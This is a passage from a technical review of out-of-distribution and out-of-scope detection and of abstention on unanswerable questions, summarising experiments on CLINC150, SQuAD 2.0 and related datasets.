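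Let s stand for the semantic features of a text, b for its background features and y for its label. Arora and colleagues assume that the background is independent of both the label and the semantic features. The probability of the whole text is then p(s) × p(b), so it falls when the background becomes unusual. The probability of a label given the text is

p(y | s, b) = p(s | y) p(b) p(y) / [p(s) p(b)] = p(s | y) p(y) / p(s)

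The background term cancels, so an ideal classifier would be equally confident about "a beautiful meal" and "a beautiful film" if the praise means the same thing in both.

They compared two detectors on real text. One was the MSP of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier. The other was the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model they had fine-tuned on the same task's text. Perplexity is high for text that the model predicts poorly. With SST-2 as the ordinary source, these were the results:

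| Test source | RoBERTa's accuracy | AUROC from MSP | AUROC from perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% | – | – |
| IMDb | 92.0% | 66.2% | 97.9% |
| Yelp | 94.4% | 57.5% | 98.7% |

RoBERTa labelled Yelp's business reviews slightly more accurately than the film reviews it was trained on, so it had no need to refuse them. A low detection score for MSP is therefore desirable here, although perplexity, which identified the Yelp reviews almost perfectly, is much the better detector by the usual standard.

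A simple word-count classifier can separate such datasets. Arora and colleagues trained one on examples from both sources, and its AUROC was between 96.7% and 100% on all twelve of their background-shift pairs. A neural detector that does equally well may have learned only the difference in vocabulary.

Those twelve pairs also give a rough test of whether MSP tracks accuracy. Six involve reviews, and six involve inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In five pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell by more than six points on the new source, and MSP's AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9%. In the other seven, accuracy fell by five points or less, or rose, and the AUROC was between 45.1% and 67.1%. Confidence tended to drop on the sources where accuracy dropped. The test compares whole datasets, so it doesn't show that MSP picked out the particular inputs the classifier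 got wrong.

### Where confidence and familiarity fail

MSP also worked better than perplexity when the new text differed in topic but not in style. Arora and colleagues trained on the five most common categories of news story in one dataset and tested on the other 36. MSP reached an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity 60.2%. For encyclopedia entries about kinds of things absent from the training data, the figures were 88.8% and 75.4%. Usually, none of a classifier's labels applies to such inputs.

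A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is out-of-distribution when the classifier relies on a shortcut. Models trained on inference data often learn to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. The HANS dataset tests for this shortcut with pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. MSP's AUROC on HANS was 55.0%, close to chance. Arora and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the classifier still responds to the misleading word overlap. Perplexity reached 98.3%, apparently because the sentences came from a small set of templates.

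Perplexity works poorly on repetitive text, because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. When "and true is true" was added five times to each example, perplexity's AUROC fell to 19.6%, meaning that outliers usually had lower perplexity than ordinary examples. Someone could therefore evade a perplexity-based detector by adding repeated phrases.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used RoBERTa without fine-tuning to compute an internal vector for each text. Their detector flagged texts whose vectors were far from those of the task's examples. They used posts from 20 Newsgroups as the ordinary inputs and seven other datasets as outliers. At a threshold that let 95% of ordinary posts pass, the detector let through no outliers from six of the datasets and fewer than 2% from the seventh, IMDb. On one of the inference datasets, the best of three fine-tuning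 methods let through 24.8% of outliers, while the model without fine-tuning let through none.

The researchers explain this by plotting the vectors. The pretrained model places each dataset in its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the task's cluster into smaller ones, one for each class, and spreads them apart, so that outliers end up in the gaps between them. Detection got worse as fine-tuning continued. With one fine-tuning method, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

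For new topics within the same news dataset, fine-tuning instead improved detection. Before fine-tuning, the known and unknown topics overlapped in one cluster, and 84.5% of stories on unknown topics passed. After standard fine-tuning, 46.5% passed, and the AUROC rose from 81.6% to 92.5%. The paper gives identical figures for two of the three fine-tuning methods, which may be a copying error, but the third reached an AUROC of 91.8%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

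Before fine-tuning, the model also could not classify the 20 newsgroup topics. Its accuracy was 5.3%, about what guessing would give. But its vectors recorded where a text came from, which was enough to detect outliers when their source differed clearly from the task's data. The model could hardly have been detecting the limits of a classification skill it had not yet learned.

With IMDb as the ordinary source and a distance scaled to the spread of the data, the same detector accepted only 0.4% of SST-2 reviews as ordinary. Yet a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on IMDb in the 2020 study labelled 91.0% of SST-2 reviews correctly. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that their method abstains on all OOD text, which makes it more conservative than a system that tries to answer whatever it can. They argue that this suits high-risk uses, where an expert can examine the unusual cases. In an application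 where the source of the text often changes harmlessly, the method would reject many texts that the classifier could label correctly.

### Newer language models

The choice of score still matters with larger models. Llama 2 must have seen plenty of maths problems and code in pretraining, yet Abbas and colleagues' Llama-2 toxicity classifier flagged no examples of either when it relied on MSP. Pretraining on such text is therefore not enough to make a classifier's output probabilities a reliable warning.

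Models that generate text have no fixed list of classes, so MSP doesn't apply to them directly. Hofmann and colleagues describe a summarizer trained on BBC articles that responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, so low perplexity would not show that the summary was sound. In their own tests with PEGASUS, a summarization model trained on BBC articles, the perplexity of the summaries had an AUROC of only 41.7% at detecting articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

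The AP-OOD detector works on individual tokens because averaging can hide an outlier. Suppose an ordinary text has two tokens with the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an outlier has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses the average cannot distinguish them. AP-OOD learns directions in the vector space and gives more weight to tokens that align with them. When 95% of BBC articles passed, a distance measure based on averages also passed 92.2% of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, while AP-OOD passed 12.9%.

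Another approach compares two language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that uses the ratio between the probability a fine-tuned model gives a text and the probability its pretrained original gives it. The logarithm of this ratio is

score(x) = ln p_fine-tuned(x) − ln p_pretrained(x)

A rare name lowers a text's probability both before and after fine-tuning, and a repeated phrase raises it in both cases, so these effects should largely cancel, leaving mainly the change due to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on film reviews should raise the probability of a film review more than that of a computer manual. The method might avoid some of perplexity's mistakes on repetitive text, but it still measures how closely a text resembles the task's data.

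The survey also cites a study by Liu and colleagues of LLaMA models of several sizes, in which fine-tuning on task data could improve detection. Uppaal and colleagues also found an improvement when the outliers came from the same dataset, but the decline they found on distant text appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. The effect of fine-tuning probably depends on how different the outliers are and which score the detector uses.

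All these methods need a reference set of ordinary inputs. A specialized summarizer has one, but a general chatbot accepts questions on almost any subject, so it is hard to define which inputs are OOD. PEGASUS and Llama 2 are also years older than the chatbots of 2026, so results from them may not apply to newer models.

### What outlier training still adds

The 2020 study did not apply outlier exposure to its transformers, so it cannot show whether the gains from pretraining and outlier exposure add up. The experiments in the previous section suggest that this depends on the outliers. Pretraining alone did not enable Xu and colleagues' BERT classifiers to recognize new classes well. Adding Wikipedia outliers helped little, perhaps partly because BERT had already learned from Wikipedia in pretraining, but adding real examples of those classes helped a great deal.

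Outlier training may help less than it appears to on text from a very different source. Abbas and colleagues' detector caught every maths problem after outlier training, but their baseline was MSP. Distances in a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned might have caught the same problems without any outliers, given how well they separated newsgroup posts from other datasets. A fair test of outlier training would also compare it with the best detector that uses no outliers.

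Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closer to such a test, because training with damaged film reviews as outliers improved the detection of Yelp reviews even compared with a distance-based detector trained without outliers. But RoBERTa can label about 94% of Yelp reviews correctly after training on SST-2, so much of the measured gain could be over-refusal.

To train AP-OOD with auxiliary outliers, Hofmann and colleagues convert the squared distance d² between a text and the ordinary data into a probability of exp(−d²) that the text is ordinary. A distance of zero gives 100%, and a squared distance of 3 gives about 5%. Training moves ordinary examples closer to the ordinary data and auxiliary outliers further from it. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a detector should be able to benefit from a small set of outliers, because a large and varied set isn't always available. One example is a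 system that translates from a language with few speakers.

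## Training on out-of-scope requests to a dialogue assistant

A dialogue assistant usually handles a fixed list of intents, which are the actions a user may want. A bank's assistant, for example, may have intents for checking a balance and blocking a card. A classifier matches each request to an intent, and if none fits, the assistant should reply that it can't help. Out-of-scope requests are written in the same style as ordinary ones, so detecting them takes more than recognizing an unfamiliar kind of text.

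### The CLINC150 dataset

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, in ten domains including banking, travel, cooking and small talk. Another 1,200 queries match none of the intents.

Paid crowd workers wrote all the queries. Some out-of-scope queries came from workers who tried to write a query for one intent but produced one that fitted none of the 150. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on topics taken from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt to keep the topics varied. Only about 69% of the queries written for these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew all the intents had to check them. The researchers also converted every query to lower case and removed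 the final punctuation.

Vocabulary and grammar are little help in telling the resulting outliers from in-scope requests. For example, "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope and "create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, but a person couldn't know that without seeing the list of intents.

The training set has 100 queries for each intent and 100 out-of-scope queries. A variant increases the number of out-of-scope queries to 250. The test set has 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. Larson and colleagues report in-scope accuracy, the share of in-scope queries that get the right intent, and out-of-scope recall, the share of out-of-scope queries that the system rejects.

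### Three ways to reject a request

They compared three methods. One adds a 151st class for out-of-scope queries and trains it like any other intent. Another trains only on the 150 intents and rejects a query if its MSP falls below a threshold. The two-stage method first uses a separate classifier to decide whether a query is in scope, then passes accepted queries to a classifier for the 150 intents. BERT gave these results:

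| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Two-stage, 1,000 in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Two-stage, 15,000 in-scope queries | 250, plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

When its extra class for out-of-scope requests was trained on 100 examples, the classifier missed 597 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries. Each ordinary intent also has 100 training examples, but those all ask for one thing, whereas the out-of-scope examples cover many topics. With another 150 out-of-scope examples, the classifier caught 189 more queries and lost almost no in-scope accuracy. The researchers also changed the balance of the training data by halving the number of in-scope examples. Out-of-scope recall then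 rose for all seven classifiers they tested with an extra class, although BERT's rose by less than a point.

The threshold did better than an extra class trained on 100 out-of-scope queries, even though its classifier was trained on none. The threshold still depended on such queries, because Larson and colleagues chose it using validation data that contained 100 of them.

### Choosing the threshold

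The validation data also contained 3,000 in-scope queries, and the researchers picked the threshold with the best score over all of it. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference*, criticize this choice. If A is in-scope accuracy and R is out-of-scope recall, the overall accuracy is

(A + rR) / (1 + r), where r = 100/3,000

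The earlier formula therefore gives one point of in-scope accuracy the same weight as 30 points of out-of-scope recall. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximized the sum of the two measures. Their RoBERTa classifier reached 92.9% in-scope accuracy and 90.2% out-of-scope recall, which gives a score of 92.8 under the earlier formula. BERT scores higher, at 94.8, with 96.2% in-scope accuracy and 52.3% out-of-scope recall, even though it misses nearly half of the out-of-scope queries.

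Some of the improvement may come from using RoBERTa instead of BERT. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) later provided a closer comparison by training a RoBERTa model of the same size with an extra class and 250 out-of-scope examples. Its in-scope accuracy was 96.0%, but its out-of-scope recall was 58.1%, far lower than that of the thresholded model, which was trained without out-of-scope examples.

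The two models also differed in how readily they rejected queries. Precision is the share of rejected queries that are out of scope, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Rodrigues and Vas report an F1 of 73.0% for RoBERTa, which implies a precision of about 98%, or about 11 in-scope queries rejected out of 4,500. The thresholded model's precision was 76.7%, so it rejected about 274. The low recall of the extra class is therefore partly due to how much probability that class needed before the classifier rejected a query. A developer could lower that requirement, for example by rejecting any query for which the classifier gives the extra class at least 10% probability. A fair comparison would fix the number of in-scope queries wrongly rejected and then compare recall.

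### Adding Wikipedia sentences

One of Larson and colleagues' experiments comes close to outlier exposure. For the two-stage method they had 15,000 in-scope training queries and only 250 out-of-scope ones, and they tried two ways to correct the imbalance. They either kept just 1,000 of the in-scope queries or kept them all and added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope side. The effect on out-of-scope recall varied by classifier:

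| Classifier | 1,000 in-scope queries, no Wikipedia | 15,000 in-scope queries, with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 22.7% | 31.4% |
| Support vector machine | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| ConvNet | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| Network using sentence embeddings | 52.8% | 32.4% |
| BERT | 46.5% | 40.4% |

With Wikipedia added, encyclopedia sentences made up 98% of the out-of-scope training examples. A classifier can recognize nearly all of them by their length, their grammar or the absence of phrases like "can you" and "my", without learning anything about what the assistant can do. The other 2% were 250 out-of-scope queries in the same style as the 15,000 in-scope ones. A classifier that accepted every query and rejected every encyclopedia sentence would be wrong on less than 1% of its training data, but it would accept out-of-scope queries such as "create a contact labeled mom". This was less of a problem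 in the 2018 experiments with WikiText-2, because most of their test outliers also differed from the task data in style.

The two classifiers whose recall fell both start from pretrained sentence representations. These may already separate encyclopedia text from spoken-style requests, in which case training on the Wikipedia sentences would have given the classifiers little new information.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the two conditions also differ in the number of in-scope queries. Training on 15 times as many in-scope queries might by itself make BERT more likely to classify a new query as in-scope. The ConvNet may also have improved because of the extra queries rather than the Wikipedia sentences. The experiment lacked a control in which a two-stage classifier was trained on all 15,000 in-scope queries and the 250 out-of-scope ones, without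 Wikipedia sentences. It also used in-scope and out-of-scope labels, so it doesn't test the uniform targets of outlier exposure.

### Mixing known intents

Outliers for this task need to be closer to the requests an assistant supports. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made such outliers from the in-scope data. They took the vectors h_a and h_b that BERT computed for two requests with different intents and mixed them:

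h_out = θh_a + (1 − θ)h_b

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.5, the mixture lies halfway between, say, a request to transfer money and a request for a balance. It matches no actual sentence but falls in the gap between two known intents. Uppaal and colleagues found that outliers tend to end up in such gaps after fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues trained an extra class on these mixtures and on open-domain sentences from Yelp, IMDb and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, with roughly four mixtures for every open-domain sentence.

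To test the method, they withheld some of CLINC150's intents from training and counted requests for them as unknown, along with the 1,200 out-of-scope queries. The table gives the F1 for unknown requests. The density-based detector, which used no outliers in training, was the strongest of the earlier methods they tested on CLINC150. The last column gives the calculated score for a system that rejects every request.

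| Intents known | Open-domain outliers only | Mixtures only | Both | Density-based detector | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 89% |
| 50% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% | 84.2% | 75% |
| 75% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% | 83.1% | 58% |

A classifier trained with open-domain sentences as its only outliers did worse than a plain MSP threshold, which scored between 57.8% and 73.2%. It caught only about 23% of unknown requests when a quarter of the intents were known. This fits the explanation for the Wikipedia result, and here the amount of in-scope data stayed the same.

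When only a quarter of the intents are known, about 80% of the test requests are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would score slightly higher than the 87.8% for mixtures alone. Results with more known intents are more informative. With 75% known, mixtures alone scored below the density-based detector, and adding open-domain sentences raised the classifier's score to about three points above the detector's. The two kinds of outlier seem to complement each other, since mixtures lie between known intents and open-domain sentences lie further away.

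The same effect complicates a result from Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*. Their method uses no outliers, but draws boundaries around clusters of known requests and rejects requests outside all of them. They found that the F1 of every method they tested fell as the share of known intents rose, which they attribute to greater overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. But F1 also falls when unknown requests become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A detector that catches 90% of unknown requests and wrongly rejects 10% of known ones has an F1 of about 94% when 80% of requests are unknown, and 88% when 41% are.

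Matching the style of the open-domain outliers made little difference when training already included the mixtures. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the general sentences with questions from a bank's customers, overall accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.4% when a quarter of the intents were known, but fell from 88.1% to 87.2% when three quarters were known. CLINC150 includes banking intents, so some of these supposed outliers may have been ordinary requests.

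Training on too many mixtures can also lower accuracy. When Zhan and colleagues used 5,000 per training batch, accuracy dropped on a dataset of banking requests, and they suspect that some mixtures fell within known intents. Generated news stories caused a similar problem when they belonged to classes the classifier already knew. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) reused both kinds of outlier and got its best results with only about 500 of each.

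### Requests close to the supported ones

Users are especially likely to ask for something just beyond what an assistant supports. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, doubted that CLINC150 tests assistants well on such requests. They read 100 of its out-of-scope queries and found only four related to banking and none to credit cards, so for an assistant that handles only banking, most of these queries are far off topic. Larson and colleagues describe CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as often similar in topic to in-scope ones, which may still be true of the other eight domains.

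The 2021 study therefore made new outliers by removing intents from a single domain. From CLINC150's 15 banking intents, the researchers removed five that were easy to confuse with the rest, including the one for asking when a bill is due. The one for asking how much a bill is stayed in scope. They did the same for credit cards, and they removed 27 intents at random from Banking77, a dataset of 77 finely divided banking intents. They trained each classifier on five examples per remaining intent, with no outliers, and chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on validation data. RoBERTa's results were:

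| Assistant | Accuracy, related outliers | Recall, related outliers | Accuracy, unrelated outliers | Recall, unrelated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 83.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| Credit cards | 64.5% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 96.7% |
| Banking77 | 43.0% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 93.9% |

In-scope accuracy differs between the two tests because each has its own threshold. For credit cards, catching 87% of related out-of-scope requests lowered in-scope accuracy by nearly 17 points, partly because the classifier rejected requests that were in scope.

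Shared keywords are a plausible cause of confusion between intents, but masking them evidently isn't enough to make the classifier unsure. Questions about when a bill is due and how much it is, for example, both contain "bill" and "pay". When Zhang and colleagues masked the five most common shared words in each confusing pair of intents, most of the errors remained. After masking, one question about when to pay a water bill kept little more than "what day" and "my water", yet the classifier assigned it to the bill-balance intent with 84% confidence.

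There is also a limit to how well confidence can identify out-of-scope requests. The question about the due date was in scope until the researchers removed its intent from the list, and its wording did not change. A model therefore needs either the list of functions or examples from both sides of the boundary to learn where the assistant's scope ends.

### Language models that read the list of intents

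A developer can list the supported intents in a language model's prompt and instruct the model to answer "out of scope" if none fits. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) found that language models struggled to detect out-of-scope requests. As the list grew longer, detection declined more steeply than in-scope accuracy. Detection improved when the intents were narrowly defined.

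Rodrigues and Vas report better results from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Given the 150 intents and no training examples, it rejected 85.6% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and labelled 89.2% of the in-scope ones correctly. They conclude that it abstains far better than RoBERTa, whose recall was 58.1%. But the thresholded RoBERTa from 2020 reached 90.2% recall and 92.9% in-scope accuracy on the same test set. About 84% of Haiku's rejections were correct, against about 77% for the 2020 model, which gives Haiku a slightly higher F1. Haiku's main advantage is that it needed no labelled data, whereas the 2020 model used 15,000 in-scope training queries and 100 out-of-scope validation queries. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Haiku may have seen some of it in training.

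A language model can adapt to a new list of intents without retraining. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa, trained on the first app, scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because it had no labels for the second app's intents. Haiku scored about 94% on both when given the right list for each. A more direct test of scope would be to give Haiku the first app's list with the second app's requests and count how many it rejects.

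Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, turned that idea into a training method. In their system, a small classifier handles the requests it can classify with high confidence and passes the others to Llama 3.1 8B, with descriptions of the three most likely intents. The language model chooses one of these or labels the request out of scope. To train it, the researchers used each request twice. "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" might appear once with "transfer" among the candidates and "transfer" as the target, and once with three other intents and "out of scope" as the target. Because the same request has different targets, the model has to compare it with the candidates to answer correctly.

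On real requests to a deployed assistant, when the language model decided every case, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the requests the model rejected were in scope. On three public datasets, in-scope accuracy fell by 0.2 to 6.3 points. Zaera and colleagues report that training on one dataset's intent descriptions can help on another's, which suggests that the model learned something about making the comparison as well as which requests to reject.

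The out-of-scope examples may still be too easy. The wrong candidate intents are chosen at random, so most have little to do with the request, and the model could learn to accept any candidate on roughly the right topic. It might then give the balance of a water bill to someone who asked when the bill was due. Using the most similar wrong intents as candidates would directly train the model to tell similar intents apart.

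## Unanswerable questions and selective question answering in reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, a model receives a question and a passage, and whether it should answer depends on the passage. The answer is usually a span, a run of words copied from the text. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a widely used collection of such questions, written by crowd workers about paragraphs from Wikipedia. In SQuAD 1.1, every question has an answer in its paragraph. A model can therefore do well by choosing the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the span answers it.

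### Questions written to look answerable

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD 1.1 to create SQuAD 2.0. For each paragraph, crowd workers wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from the text. Each question had to mention something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. The workers also saw the SQuAD 1.1 questions, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

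One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't give it, but a careless reader might answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

Both rules were meant to block shortcuts. If unanswerable questions had nothing to do with their paragraphs, a program could detect them by counting shared words. If a question asked for a company and the paragraph named none, a program could tell from the type of answer alone that the question was unanswerable.

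Rajpurkar and his co-authors sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by what made them unanswerable. In 65, the writer had made the question conflict with the passage by swapping a name, number or date, using an antonym, adding or removing a negation, or asking about something incompatible with what the passage described. Another 24 asked for information that the passage didn't give, and four set a condition that nothing in the passage met. The remaining seven were answerable after all.

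A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 assigns probabilities to the possible answer spans and to the question having no answer. For unanswerable training questions, the target is "no answer". The model abstains when its no-answer probability exceeds a threshold chosen on development data. The no-answer option is similar to an extra class for out-of-scope requests, except that whether a question is answerable depends on the passage it is paired with.

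The usual score is F1, which here measures how many words a predicted answer shares with the correct one. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 100% and any answer scores zero. The best model in 2018 scored 66.3% on the test set, compared with 89.5% for people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9%.

Unanswerable questions that the researchers generated automatically were much easier than those in SQuAD 2.0. They made some by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article, and others by swapping names, numbers and antonyms according to fixed rules. When they trained and tested the same kind of model on each set, its best F1 was 83.0% with swapped paragraphs, 89.6% with rule-based edits and 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. As with outlier exposure, a model can learn to reject one kind of negative example almost perfectly without learning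 much about harder ones.

### Cues for abstaining

Models soon became much better at SQuAD 2.0, but they could have done so partly by learning how crowd workers write unanswerable questions. For *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), Sen and Saffari counted negative words in the training questions. They found that 85% of the questions containing "n't" were unanswerable, as were 89% of those containing "never". In four other reading-comprehension datasets, the figures ranged from 6% to 48%.

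They then negated the test questions, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and measured how often models still gave the original answer. A BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept less than 3% of its earlier F1, while models trained on the other datasets kept between 48% and 94%. The SQuAD model may have understood the negation best, or it may have treated "n't" as a sign to abstain.

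Another of their results is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it appears. The SQuAD model scored an F1 of 49.5% without the question and 75.6% with it. But 50.1% of the test questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would have scored slightly higher than the model did without the question. The model may have abstained on almost everything, which is sensible when there is no question.

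The result with only the first word of each question is more worrying. F1 fell to 22.8%, and even if all of that came from correct abstentions, the model answered at least 54% of the unanswerable questions after seeing only a word such as "who" or "what". No passage can establish the answer to such a fragment. The model may have learned to abstain when something in the question conflicts with the passage, rather than whenever the passage fails to support an answer.

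*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (Tran, Do et al., 2023) also suggests that conflict triggers abstention. For answerable questions, the researchers added to each passage a sentence that closely matched the question but contained "not". One question was which choice is usually left independent, and the answer in the passage was "encoding". They added a sentence about a "base64 choice" that is left "not independent". The correct answer was still in the passage, so the models should have answered as before.

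Three transformers trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 57 to 61 F1 points. Each switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 38% to 45% of all questions. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that best matches the question and predict from that sentence alone whether an answer exists.

Their other experiments are more favourable to SQuAD 2.0. They added distracting sentences without negation and compared RoBERTa models trained on SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 1.1 model went from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of questions. The SQuAD 2.0 model did so on 8.0%, but it abstained on another 20.5% that it had answered correctly before.

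These abstentions were over-refusals in the sense that the passage still contained the answer, but the SQuAD 2.0 model tended to abstain where its answer was more likely to be wrong. Its best available answers had an F1 of 44.7% on the questions where it abstained, compared with 75.1% over all the altered questions when the researchers removed the option to abstain.

Training on unanswerable questions also made the models better at answering questions about passages with distracting sentences. With abstention disabled, RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 4.6 points higher on such passages than RoBERTa trained on SQuAD 1.1. Across five other datasets and all three transformers, the average advantage on such passages was 3.0 points. Without distracting sentences, the two versions did about equally well on SQuAD's answerable questions when they had to answer. When allowed to abstain, RoBERTa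 trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost 6.6 points of F1 on these questions because it declined to answer some of them.

### Simpler questions from another source

If training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches a model to notice missing information, the model should do well on easier questions about shorter texts. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with 734 questions about events described in single sentences. About a third of the questions were answerable. Another third were unanswerable, but the sentence contained a distractor of the right type. For example, "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" mentions a place, but not where she lost the seat. The rest were unanswerable and had no such distractor, such as "When was the arrest?" asked about "He was arrested for his crimes".

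They fine-tuned BERT Large on SQuAD 2.0. Some versions had earlier training on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning that it does neither. The F1 scores for unanswerable questions are simply the percentages on which the model abstained:

| Test questions | SQuAD 2.0 only | MNLI with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 |
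|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | 78.4 | 81.1 | 79.2 |
| New, answerable | 62.4 | 78.1 | 71.7 |
| New, unanswerable with a distractor | 20.8 | 26.0 | 46.4 |
| New, unanswerable without a distractor | 28.5 | 47.2 | 75.6 |

The model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 failed to abstain on over 70% of the questions whose sentence contained nothing of the type asked for. This may be partly because, to make SQuAD 2.0 difficult, crowd workers had to make sure that each passage contained a plausible answer, so the training data would have had few examples without one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the model did even worse when there was a distractor.

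The difference between conflict and missing information fits the results better. The sentence about the arrest leaves out the time, but it doesn't contradict the question "When was the arrest?" MNLI's neutral label directly trains a model to recognize such cases. The two-label version, which distinguished contradictions from everything else, helped much less on unanswerable questions, although it had the same number of examples. It did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0 itself, so a developer who chose between the two versions by that score would have picked the one that transferred worse.

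Some of the gain may instead come from the length of MNLI's examples, which are short like the new test sentences, whereas SQuAD's passages are paragraphs. Training on MNLI also improved answers to the answerable questions, so it probably helped the model handle short texts in general. Even with three labels, the model still answered more than half of the questions that had a distractor.

People who search for information also produce unanswerable questions, without trying to mislead anyone. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, compared SQuAD 2.0 with Natural Questions, a set of Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages, and TyDi QA, which has questions by native speakers of 11 languages. They measured how often a system correctly judged whether the text contained an answer:

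| Dataset | Always the most common label | Question alone | Question and text | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 94.1% | – |
| Natural Questions | 58.9% | 72.7% | 82.5% | 78.9% |
| TyDi QA | 58.2% | 70.2% | 79.4% | 86.9% |

On SQuAD 2.0, the question alone gave some information, but the passage gave much more. Cues in the question such as "never" therefore account for only a small part of the high scores.

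Each dataset was tested with a different system trained on that dataset, so the table doesn't measure transfer. But it suggests that natural unanswerable questions are harder to recognize. In Natural Questions, this is partly because people disagree about which questions the page answers. In TyDi QA, people agreed more often than the system was right, so the system still did worse than people. Many of the natural questions have answers elsewhere. For example, one person asked how many Indian states have an international border, but the accompanying page was a general article about borders. It would be correct for a reading-comprehension system to abstain here and for a chatbot without the page to answer.

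More recent language models do better on SQuAD 2.0. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that frontier models answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of its unanswerable questions, while open-weight models not fine-tuned for the task answered between 28.9% and 51.1%. Fine-tuning three open-weight models reduced both wrongly answered questions and wrong abstentions. These results again come from the dataset used for training, which has been public since 2018. Tests on many other kinds of unanswerable question are covered with the recent work on reinforcement learning.

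### Predicting errors on an unseen dataset

A model may answer a question wrongly even when the passage clearly contains the answer. Kamath and colleagues' 2020 study of selective question answering concerned such errors. All its main datasets contained only answerable questions, so abstaining was useful only when the model would otherwise give a wrong answer.

They trained a BERT model on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from an unseen dataset. They used five other datasets: NewsQA, about news articles; TriviaQA and SearchQA, which pair quiz questions with text from the web; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one place; and Natural Questions. For each test, one of the five supplied the unseen questions and another supplied 2,000 questions that the developer could use in advance. They averaged the results over all 20 combinations.

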